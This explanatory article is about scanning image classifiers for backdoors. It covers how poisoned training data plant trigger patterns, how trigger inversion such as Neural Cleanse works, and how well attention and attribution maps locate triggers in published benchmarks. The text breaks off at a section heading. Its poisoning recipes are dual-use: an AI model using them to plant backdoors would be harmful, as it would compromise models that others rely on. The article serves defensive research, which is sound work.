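# Using attention maps to find candidate trigger regions when scanning a classifier for backdoors

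## What is a hidden backdoor, and why does a scanner need candidate regions?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the kind of traffic sign in front of a car. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model. When an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs a class the attacker chose, called the target class. On all other inputs it works normally. Training a large network can take weeks of computing, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that in both cases a dishonest trainer can deliver a network with a backdoor. The user's obvious check is to measure accuracy on images set aside for testing, but the model passes because those images do not contain the trigger.

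### How poisoned training data plant a backdoor

Wang, Yao and colleagues built a backdoored traffic-sign classifier to test *Neural Cleanse*, an early method for finding backdoors in finished models. They used GTSRB, a German benchmark of traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. They picked a target class at random, painted a trigger, a 4x4 white square, into the bottom right corner of a portion of the training images, and changed the labels of those images to the target class. Then they trained a network on the mixture in the usual way. Across the four recognition tasks they attacked like this, the tampered ("poisoned") images made up 10% to 20% of the training data.

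The attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying images that the model assigns to the target class, was 97.40% on the traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a model trained on untouched data, a difference unlikely to make a buyer suspicious.

Ordinary training is enough to produce a backdoor. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the training loss as a sum of two parts, one over the benign images and one over the poisoned images. The shapes and colours of signs predict the labels of the benign images but not those of the poisoned images, which show signs of every kind under one label and have only the trigger square in common. The easiest way to lower the total loss is to keep the normal features and add a square detector that overrides them. Gu and colleagues saw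 something similar in one of their own traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with this trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

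### Triggers as a mask and a pattern

One formula describes how an attacker stamps a trigger on an image. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$,

$$x'_{ij} = (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ is the image with the trigger. The pattern $p$ contains the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pattern replaces each pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the pattern is white (255). A mask value of 1 turns the pixel white, and 0 leaves it at 100. A value of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, a slightly lighter grey.

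The white square is a patch trigger, a small visible pattern confined to one part of the image. Its mask is 1 on 16 pixels and 0 on the other 1,008.

A blended trigger uses the same small mask value everywhere, so a faint pattern covers the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced it for face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), using a Hello Kitty drawing and an image of random noise as patterns. They found that the attack works better with a stronger blend, so the attacker can use a weak blend in the poisoned training images, which somebody might inspect, and a stronger one when carrying out the attack. In their experiments, adding 115 poisoned images to a training set drawn from a collection of around 600,000 could be enough for a success rate above 80%.

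Warped triggers do not fit the formula because they add no pattern. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) slightly shift the image's own pixels. They draw random displacements for a coarse grid of control points, interpolate them smoothly to every pixel, and apply the same displacements to every image they poison.

All the triggers described so far are fixed in advance. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) calls these universal triggers and distinguishes them from sample-specific triggers, which vary with the image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) noted that most earlier attacks used the same trigger for every image, and proposed a sample-specific attack in which a second network computes a new pattern $p$ from each image $x$.

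Where a defender should look depends on the type of trigger. A patch trigger sits in one place, but a blended trigger covers the whole image and a warp can move pixels anywhere in it. Any single region therefore contains only a piece of a blended or warping trigger, and that piece may or may not activate the backdoor on its own.

### What the defender holds

Defenders start from different materials, and the materials decide what they can ask.

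- A defender with the trained model and some clean images can ask whether the model has a backdoor, for which target class, and what the trigger looks like. This is model scanning. None of the defender's images shows the trigger.
- A defender with the model and a suspicious input, say a picture that a running system has just received, can ask whether this picture carries a trigger and in which part of it the trigger lies.
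- A defender with the training set can ask which of its images somebody tampered with, and can remove those images and train again.

Guo, Tondi and Barni use nearly the same division, with defences at the model, data and training-dataset levels. Nguyen and Tran likewise sort defences into model, testing-time and training defences. A check on incoming pictures has to be fast because it runs on every input, whereas a model scan can take hours because it happens once. A defender can inspect the training set only when the attacker did not do the training, which rules this out for anyone who bought or downloaded the model.

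Methods that work in one of these situations do not always work in another. In *TABOR*, a model-scanning method that builds on Neural Cleanse, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) considered borrowing techniques that find the trigger in a suspicious input. They decided against it because their defender has no input with a trigger in it.

Computing a gradient in the normal way requires the model's weights. A defender who can only submit pictures and read the outputs (the black-box case) would have to estimate gradients from many queries.

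### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse finds a trigger that appears in none of the available images by reconstructing it, a procedure known as trigger inversion. In a clean model, it should take a large change to get pictures of every other sign classified as "stop", since the change has to outweigh everything that makes them look like other signs. In a backdoored model, changing 16 pixels is enough for the target class. The smallest change that sends all images into a class should therefore be abnormally small for the target class.

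To find that smallest change, Wang and colleagues fix a class $y_t$ and search for a mask and a pattern together:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $x'$ is each image after stamping, and $f(x')$ is the model's prediction for it. The loss $\ell$ (cross-entropy, the standard measure of classification error) is small when the model puts the stamped images into class $y_t$. The penalty $|m|$ is the sum of all mask values, which is 16 for an opaque 4x4 square. Without the penalty, the optimiser could set the mask to 1 everywhere and replace each picture with a complete image of the class. This would work on any model, so it would not reveal a backdoor. The weight $\lambda$ balances the loss against the penalty, and is adjusted during the run so that more than 99% of the stamped images still land in the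 class. Mask values can vary continuously between 0 and 1, which allows gradient descent on the mask.

The scanner repeats the run for every class because the target class is unknown. On the traffic-sign model, the run for the true target class returned a mask of size 14.71, in the same corner as the real square.

What counts as abnormally small? Wang and colleagues use an anomaly index that rests on medians. If $s_i$ is the mask size for class $i$,

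$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances $|s_i - \text{median}(s)|$. The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 marks an outlier, and the authors flag outliers only at the small end.

Here is an invented model with ten classes.

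| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 61 | 54 | 70 | 12 | 59 | 74 | 50 | 66 | 57 | 63 |
| Distance from median | 1 | 6 | 10 | 48 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The mask sizes, in order, are 12, 50, 54, 57, 59, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 74, so the median is 60, halfway between 59 and 61. Their distances from the median, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 6, 6, 10, 10, 14 and 48, so the MAD is 6. The denominator is 1.4826 × 6 = 8.9. Class 3's score is 48 / 8.9 = 5.4, and the scanner flags it.

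The index uses medians because the outlier barely changes them. Class 3 distorts both the mean of these sizes (56.6) and the standard deviation (16.4), so it would lie only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. A bigger trigger could still escape detection. For example, if the smallest mask for class 3 measured 45, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would drop to 15 / 8.9 = 1.7, below the cut-off.

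In the paper's own tests on real models, all six backdoored models scored above 3 on the index, and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method also flagged some classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 in a face-recognition model covering 1,283 people.

Trigger inversion has known weaknesses, which are the reason to look for a way to narrow the search. In the TABOR paper, Guo and colleagues point out that the optimiser always returns some mask and pattern, even for a clean model, because the loss surface of a deep network has many local minima. On a backdoored model, it may settle on a "trigger" that hardly overlaps with the real one. They report that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely once the trigger's size, shape and location vary. They were evaluating a competitor to their own method, but Wang and colleagues' own results show a milder version of the problem.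 For two models whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite chosen neurons, the reconstructed trigger looked different from the original and appeared elsewhere in the image. The scan still caught both backdoors, which is enough to decide whether to trust the model, but the reconstructions would mislead anyone trying to locate the real trigger.

The method also depends on two assumptions, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) state in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*. The reconstructed trigger for the target class must be small, and all images must share it. A blended trigger fits the first assumption poorly, and a sample-specific trigger violates the second. Wang, Mei and colleagues add in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that this kind of inversion looks for a fixed pixel pattern and misses triggers such as a change in the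 image's artistic style.

### The size of the search

Inversion adjusts the mask over the whole image at once, which keeps the computation manageable but means the mask can settle in the wrong place. The alternative is to test one region at a time, which takes more computation the more regions there are.

A 3x3 square fits into a 32x32 image in 30 × 30 = 900 positions. A 20x20 square fits into a 224x224 image, a common input size for larger networks, in 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions. These counts assume that the defender knows the trigger's size and shape. Allowing squares of every size in the 32x32 image gives 11,440 regions, and allowing every upright rectangle gives 278,784. The defender doesn't know the target class either, so with 43 classes of traffic sign there are about 12 million combinations of rectangle and class.

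Each combination then needs a pattern. A 3x3 patch in colour has 27 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^65 possible patterns. That is too many to try, so the scanner has to fit the pattern by optimisation. On the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total. A version that stops early for unpromising classes cut the total to 1.3 hours. If fitting a pattern at a single position also took 14.6 seconds, the 42,025 positions of the 20x20 square would take about a week for one class.

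Scanners therefore use candidate regions, which are parts of the image selected for closer testing. Ten or twenty good candidates keep the number of tests manageable, but choosing them is difficult. A bad choice wastes time and can also hide the backdoor, because a scanner that tests only its candidates will miss a trigger that lies outside all of them.

### Three kinds of attention map

An attention map scores how much each location in an image influences the model. A trigger in the image often scores high, so a scanner can rank regions by score to find candidates. Each map applies to only one image. Researchers use three kinds of map, which measure different things.

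The input gradient measures how fast the model's loss, or its score for a class, changes as each pixel changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the value for every pixel and colour channel, so the map has the same resolution as the image. However, it is less good at separating classes. *Grad-CAM*, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, notes that on a photograph of a cat and a dog, the gradient map for "cat" is almost identical to the one for "dog".

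Their own method, Grad-CAM, gives up resolution to get maps that differ by class. It works on feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces, each recording where in the image some learned feature occurs. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$ (taken before the final step that converts scores into probabilities), every feature map $A^k$ receives a weight, the average of the score's gradient over the $Z$ cells of that map:

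$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The map $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Take two feature maps of 2x2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the gradients of the class score be 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 over the cells of the first map, and −0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 over the cells of the second. The averages give the weights 0.5 and −0.3. The weighted sum and the final map are

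$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.3\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.6 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad L^c = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the top left quarter of the image stands out. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because they want only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other things as well and located objects less accurately.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. On VGG-16, a standard network for 224x224 images, the last convolutional layer yields a 14x14 grid. Each cell covers 16x16 pixels, so a 20x20 trigger spans only a few cells. Grad-CAM still located ordinary objects better than input gradients did on the ImageNet photo benchmark, where boxes drawn from its maps had an error rate of 56.51%, compared with 61.12% for gradients. Both rates also count a wrong label as an error.

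Self-attention weights exist only in transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and represents each tile by a list of numbers. In every layer, it compares each tile with all the tiles, including itself, and turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then updates the tile's numbers using a weighted average of numbers computed from all the tiles. For example, three tiles with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model computes these weights in the forward pass, without gradients, and they are not specific to any class. A large weight means that one tile uses a lot of information from another at that layer, but not necessarily that the final output depends on it.

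The literature calls all three "attention", sometimes within a single paper. In the adversarial-probe paper, Wang and colleagues illustrate "model attention" with Grad-CAM maps of images that carry triggers, but select regions with the input gradient of the loss, which they also call attention. A Grad-CAM map that covers a trigger is weak evidence that the input gradient would rank the same pixels highest, and it gives no information about a transformer's attention weights.

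## When the trigger is in the image, how much of it does the map cover?

A researcher who plants a backdoor knows which pixels form the trigger, so they can check an attention map against those pixels. Several groups have done this, all with maps made from images that contain the trigger. This is an easier situation for a defender than having only images without it.

### A test on 36 backdoored networks

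Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half had one target class and a trigger that was a greyscale square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger that differed from the others in texture, colour or shape.

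They compared seven methods on 100 test images. Four methods use gradients:

- the plain input gradient
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network
- Grad-CAM
- guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel

The other three methods change the image and record how the classifier's output changes, so they work without the classifier's weights. Occlusion slides a covering window across the image. Feature ablation alters blocks of a fixed grid. LIME alters many different combinations of image parts and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights show how much each part matters.

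To turn each map into a region, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector over it and drew the smallest box that held all the edges. If $B$ is the box around the true trigger and $B'$ the box from the map, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Their second score, the recovering rate, measures whether the box contains what the backdoor needs. They pasted the original, clean pixels back into the box and counted how many images the network then assigned to the true class.

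Some of their results for networks with one target class (each cell gives the IoU, then the recovering rate):

| Network | Trigger | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20x20, corner | 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | 60x60, corner | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 60x60, random | 0.47 / 0.84 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.68 |
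| ResNet-50 | 20x20, corner | 0.26 / 0.56 | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 60x60, random | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.43 / 0.69 |
| AlexNet | 20x20, random | 0.57 / 0.88 | 0.02 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.91 |
| AlexNet | 60x60, random | 0.74 / 0.98 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.64 |

### Coverage and tightness

For the small corner trigger, Grad-CAM's boxes had a lower overlap score with the trigger on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16 (0.16 against 0.26), yet restoring the boxed regions repaired every image on ResNet-50 and only 63% on VGG-16. Lin and colleagues explain that the ResNet-50 box was too big and contained the whole trigger, while on VGG-16 and AlexNet the map highlighted only a small area inside the trigger.

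Here are three invented boxes for a 20x20 trigger, which has 400 pixels.

| Box | Overlap | Union | IoU | Share of trigger covered | Share of box that is trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50x50, contains the trigger | 400 | 2,500 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 8x8, inside the trigger | 64 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 20x20, shifted sideways by 10 pixels | 200 | 600 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two boxes have the same IoU, but pasting clean pixels into the first removes the whole trigger, while pasting them into the second leaves 84% of it. The shifted box has twice the IoU of the big box but misses half the trigger.

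IoU combines two properties that matter differently to a defender. Coverage is the share of the trigger that lies inside the box, and tightness is the share of the box that is trigger. These are called recall and precision in information retrieval. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses both because selecting the whole image always gives a coverage of 1. The recovering rate has the same weakness, since a box around the whole picture would restore every image that the network classifies correctly when clean.

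It matters more that a candidate box covers the trigger than that it fits tightly, at least while the box is small compared with the image. If the box misses the trigger, the scanner searches the wrong place, however many fits it runs. A loose box that covers the trigger takes more fits than a perfectly tight one, which would need only one, but the extra time is manageable. A 20x20 square has 31 × 31 = 961 possible positions in a 50x50 box, compared with 42,025 in a whole 224x224 image. At the 14.6 seconds per fit assumed in the previous section, trying every position in the box takes about four hours for one class, instead of a week for the whole image.

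Lin and colleagues show an AlexNet example in which the box matched a small trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels left outside were still enough to cause the misclassification. Repairing the highlighted area of an incoming picture can therefore leave the trigger working. But if a fragment can activate the backdoor, a candidate region that holds only a fragment may be enough for a scanner to detect it.

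Some later work uses a cruder measure, which is whether the centre of the proposed region falls inside the trigger. *IDEA* (2026) applied it in a backdoor detector for software agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. When the trigger was a fake pop-up window and the detector correctly raised an alarm, the centre fell inside the pop-up 99.3% of the time, but the mean IoU was 0.16 and no region had an IoU above 0.5. For ordinary patches, the centre fell inside the trigger less often (86.2%), but the mean IoU was higher (0.546). *IDEA* calls its region "a pointer for the operator, not a segmentation". A scanner could also use such a pointer if it searched a generous area around it, but a correct centre does not show how large that area must be.

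### Larger triggers, random positions and the one method that found whole triggers

Most methods recovered larger triggers less well. LIME's recovering rate was between 0.86 and 0.98 for the 20x20 squares and between 0.60 and 0.81 for the 60x60 squares. For the input gradient, the effect of trigger size differed between networks. On AlexNet with random positions, its recovering rate rose from 0.88 to 0.98 as the trigger grew. On VGG-16 with a corner trigger, it fell from 0.73 to 0.24, and Lin and colleagues found that the highlighted area only surrounded the edges of the large squares.

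*MISA* (2021), which detects trigger-carrying inputs while a model is running, also reports that maps computed at the input layer approximated the trigger poorly when it was large (8x8 pixels in that study), in the centre of the image, or spread out. The maps did not help at all when the trigger was a photo filter or a smooth pattern. In one example image, where Grad-CAM and the finer-grained method DeepSHAP disagree, keeping only the Grad-CAM values above 0.8, as suggested for an earlier defence, selected clean parts of the image and missed the main part of the trigger. This is a single image, chosen in a paper that promotes a rival method, but it is consistent with Lin and colleagues' results on VGG-16 and AlexNet. A high threshold shrinks an already small region, which is unhelpful if the aim is to cover the trigger.

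Trigger position mattered most for occlusion. For 60x60 triggers, its IoU fell from 0.54 in the corner to 0.10 at random positions on VGG-16, and from 0.54 to 0.11 on ResNet-50. Occlusion's covering window moves in fixed steps and feature ablation uses a fixed grid, so a trigger at an arbitrary position straddles several windows or blocks. The input gradient on VGG-16, by contrast, had a higher recovering rate for 60x60 triggers at random positions (0.84) than in the corner (0.24). One can therefore infer little from a test with a single trigger position.

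Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME uncovered whole triggers. It had the best recovering rate, alone or tied, on 8 of the 18 networks with one target class and on 14 of the 18 with eight. Its rate was 0.96 or higher on 16 of the networks with eight target classes. On the networks with one target class, LIME's mean IoU never exceeded 0.57, so it can have matched the trigger exactly in at most a little more than half of the images. This qualifies the paper's statement that LIME often matched the trigger exactly. Some of its boxes were also much larger than the trigger. For triggers that differed in shape, LIME had an IoU of 0.18 and a recovering rate of 1.00 on VGG-16 with corner placement, the same combination that Grad-CAM produced on ResNet-50.

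LIME and the other two perturbation methods are also slower than the gradient methods, because each map takes many runs of the network. Feature ablation was the slowest, at more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

The single box encloses every edge in the map, so one stray bright spot far from the trigger stretches the box across the picture, and an image with two triggers would get one box around both. Some of the low IoU scores may therefore come from how Lin and colleagues drew the boxes rather than from the maps.

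### BackX: restoring the highest-ranked pixels

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that Lin and colleagues treat the trigger as the right answer for the map without guaranteeing that the trigger alone changes the prediction. If other parts of the image contribute, the test marks a map as wrong for correctly highlighting them. Yang and colleagues add that comparing one region with another is insensitive, because the maps can change without changing the score.

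Zhou and colleagues collected pictures of easily confused bird species, assigned each picture one of two labels at random, and then added an artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a colour shift, to the pictures with one of the labels. A network could predict the labels only by using the artefact. They trained 100 networks, and in the 70% that reached a test accuracy above 95%, nearly all of the map's total score should have fallen on the altered area. None of the five methods they tested, which included the input gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME, consistently put it there. The best method, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its score on the altered area when that area filled 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

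The benchmark by Yang and colleagues, BackX, keeps a normal classification task and works in five steps.

1. They plant a backdoor by poisoning part of the training data.
2. They run the network on clean images and on the same images with the trigger.
3. They make a map for the target class on each image with the trigger.
4. They take the highest-ranked $k$ per cent of the pixels and replace them with the clean originals.
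5. They score the repaired image.

If $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the trigger, $x$ the clean image and $S$ a mask that is 1 on the selected pixels, the repaired image is

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x}\,(1 - S) + x\,S$$

The first score is the attack success rate on the repaired images, which should fall quickly as $k$ grows. The second is trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are selected. It measures coverage directly and doesn't need a bounding box. Setting $k$ to the trigger's share of the image controls for the size of the selection. If the trigger has 50 pixels and the map's top 50 include 30 of them, recall and precision are both 0.6. A third score compares how far the repair lowers the target class with how far it restores the true class. All the methods were better at lowering the target class than at restoring the true one.

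The experiments covered nine methods on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB and ImageNet. The main trigger was a half-transparent watermark confined to a known set of pixels. The methods fall into three groups. Grad-CAM and the related FullGrad start from coarse feature maps. The input gradient, guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (which averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the image) score each pixel separately. Four variants of integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image.

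The second and third groups generally beat the coarse maps. Methods based on single gradients did best on CIFAR-10, while integrated gradients did best on GTSRB and varied less between datasets. SmoothGrad and an integrated-gradients variant called AGI located important pixels best, although AGI was unstable. Multiplying Grad-CAM by a pixel-level map, as guided Grad-CAM does, improved it substantially on all three datasets. Lin and colleagues had also found that guided Grad-CAM improved IoU, by 73% on average over Grad-CAM.

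They also found that taking absolute values hardly changed Grad-CAM's results but improved the input gradient's, since a pixel can be important whether brightening it raises or lowers the score. On ImageNet, the results for Grad-CAM, FullGrad and the plain input gradient depended more on the network's architecture than those of most other methods. The gap between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in the earlier test is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the bounding boxes.

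### Faint and sample-specific triggers

Yang and colleagues varied the watermark's visibility from 0.1 (very faint) to 1 (opaque) and trained a new network for each level. Trigger recall did not rise with visibility, and sometimes the clearer trigger was harder to remove. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network learns an obvious pattern with little adjustment of its weights, while a faint one needs finer tuning, which leaves more for the gradients to pick up. They don't test this explanation. They also varied the share of poisoned training images between 0.1% and 10%, which had little effect.

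The next experiment used the attack from the previous section, which places invisible sample-specific triggers, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Replacing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient and integrated-gradients maps was very effective at disabling these triggers. Grad-CAM and FullGrad were nearly as effective, although their maps are too coarse to follow a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel.

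That last result is a reason for caution. If a map that cannot resolve the pattern does nearly as well as one that can, the trigger is probably fragile, and replacing almost any sizeable set of pixels would break it. Yang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and they left ImageNet out of this part because replacing randomly chosen pixels was enough to disable the trigger there. Disabling a trigger is also easier than locating it, and the repair uses pixels from the clean original, which a real defender does not have.

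BackX advises defenders that invisible triggers are not necessarily harder to defend against. It says that fine-grained maps made from perturbed inputs are more useful, though they take more computation, and that users of Grad-CAM should combine it with a fine-grained map. "Perturbed inputs" here must mean methods like SmoothGrad, because BackX excluded LIME and occlusion as unreliable and computationally demanding. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding that LIME is best. Neither test covered a vision transformer's self-attention weights.

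### A baseline that ignores the model

A patch trigger is usually a conspicuous object, so a map may cover it just because it stands out. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, checked for this by comparing 16 attribution methods with an edge detector. The detector marks places where brightness changes sharply, without using the network, so any method that explains the network's behaviour should outperform it.

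They used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch triggers, including a smiley face and a strawberry. Each patch was 64x64 pixels, covered about 8% of the picture, and appeared at a random position. During training they blurred its borders so that the network could not just learn to react to sharp edges. They made maps for 100 images containing a trigger and computed the correlation between each map and a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

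Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it on average, by modest margins: the input gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling. The other ten, including guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, did not.

Five of the six perturbation methods beat the baseline on average, but only the simplest of the ten gradient methods did. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result for LIME but not with the BackX ranking, in which guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did well. Occlusion came first here with large patches at random positions, but it nearly failed under that condition in Lin and colleagues' study. The two studies may have used different window sizes and steps, and they scored the maps differently. A blurred bright area in roughly the right place scores well on a correlation over all pixels, but may not when the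 score depends on a box drawn around edges. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and combinations of features, so it may not come first for other triggers.

They regard the exercise as a best case, since someone who already has pictures with the trigger needs a map less. Most of their paper is about methods that synthesise images from the model alone. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest. By the end of it, such methods had helped people identify all of the patch triggers, but triggers based on artistic style remained hard to identify.

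More recent evidence makes the edge detector's strong result less surprising. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it was absent during training. The first group of networks did rely on the watermark, since their classification score (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was no longer informative.

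The maps barely reflected whether the watermark had been informative in training. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For all five methods they tested, whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, and whether the watermark had been informative explained at most 3%. Even maps from networks trained without watermarks highlighted the watermark, and the maps resembled the output of an edge filter.

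Their five methods did not include the plain input gradient or Grad-CAM, and a watermark that is right 80% of the time is a weaker clue than a trigger that works nearly every time. BackX also found that opaque triggers were no easier to cover than faint ones, though they should have been if only conspicuousness mattered. Still, a defender should expect maps to highlight logos, lettering and other high-contrast objects whether or not a backdoor uses them, and each of these adds a candidate region to test. A direct check would be to stamp the trigger on a photograph and compare the maps from the backdoored network and a clean one. The scores of Lin and of Casper come from backdoored networks only, so they don't show how much of the coverage is due to the backdoor and how much any visible patch would get.

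## Can the map of a clean image reveal a trigger that is not there?

Lin, Yang, Casper and their colleagues scored only maps of images that contained the trigger. A model scanner has no such image. It can map a clean photograph for any class, including the target class, but the map shows how the network responds to that photograph, and the backdoor may play no part in that response.

A hypothetical detector for the 4x4 white square shows why. Pixel brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $s$ is the total brightness of the 16 pixels in the bottom right corner. The detector computes $h = \text{ReLU}(s - 12)$, and the network adds $5h$ to the score of the target class.

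| Bottom right corner | $s$ | $h$ | Gradient at each corner pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| White trigger | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Grey road, brightness 0.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright sky, brightness 0.8 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 5 |

In the photograph with the grey corner, the trigger detector is off and a small change to any pixel leaves it off, so the input gradient there is zero even though the backdoor works perfectly. In the photograph with the bright sky, the sky switches the detector on, and the gradient is as large as it is with the trigger. Because the gradient can be zero on a clean image, some scanners perturb the clean images first so that the gradient may respond to the backdoor.

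Grad-CAM is further limited because it multiplies each feature map by its weight. The detector's contribution to the map is proportional to $h$, so the sky contributes only a fifth as much as the trigger, and the grey road contributes nothing, however large the weight is. Real networks spread a detector over many units, a few of which may be active on ordinary images, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the backdoor shows up on clean images.

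### Clean and backdoored networks side by side

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks to test how a trigger's size, position and colour affect the attack. For one setting, they also compared Grad-CAM maps from clean and backdoored networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128x128 pixels, put a black square about 10 pixels wide in the top left corner, and poisoned 2% of the training images. For each network, they made maps of images with and without the trigger, for both the true and target classes.

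| Architecture | Clean image | Trigger image, clean network | Trigger image, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Centre and centre right in both networks | No change | Shifts towards the trigger |
| ResNet-152 and VGG-19 | Same areas in both networks | No change | Shifts clearly to the trigger |
| AlexNet | Whole image, slightly different in the two networks | Little change | Whole image |

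A scanner would make the map for the target class on a clean image. In the backdoored GoogLeNet, this map highlighted the middle of the image, as it did in the clean network, and did not highlight the top left corner at all.

The comparison also includes the clean-network check that the earlier tests of coverage lacked. Stamping the square on a picture did not change the clean networks' maps. The shift in GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG therefore came from the backdoor, not from the square being conspicuous, at least for Grad-CAM and this square.

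AlexNet is a poor test case because Abad and colleagues had trouble getting it to learn the backdoor at all. They attribute its diffuse maps to this difficulty.

A bigger problem with the other three architectures is that Abad and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet and froze everything except the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers (which rescale the numbers passing through the network). The clean and backdoored networks therefore had nearly the same feature maps, and their Grad-CAM maps of clean images would probably have looked alike whatever the backdoor did. An attacker who trains the whole network has more freedom to change the features. The researchers also judged the maps by eye and did not score them.

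### Networks that rely on a hospital tag

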